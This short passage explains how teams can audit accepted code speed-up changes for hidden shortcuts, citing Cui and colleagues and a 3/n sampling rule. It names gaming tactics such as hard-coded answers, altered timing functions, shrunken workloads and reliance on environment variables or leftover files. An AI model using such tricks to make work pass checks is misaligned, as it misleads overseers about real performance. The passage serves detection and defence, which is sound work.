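An audit can find problems that nobody wrote a test for. Cui and colleagues tell auditors to look for hard-coded answers, altered timing functions, smaller workloads, and dependence on environment variables or leftover files. A team should audit a random sample of accepted changes as well as the largest speed-ups, because modest speed-ups can also break a guarantee. If the auditor finds no faults in a random sample of 60, the team can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of accepted changes are faulty, provided that the auditor would have recognised every fault. When an audit finds a new kind of shortcut, the team should write a check for it and run that check on previously accepted changes.
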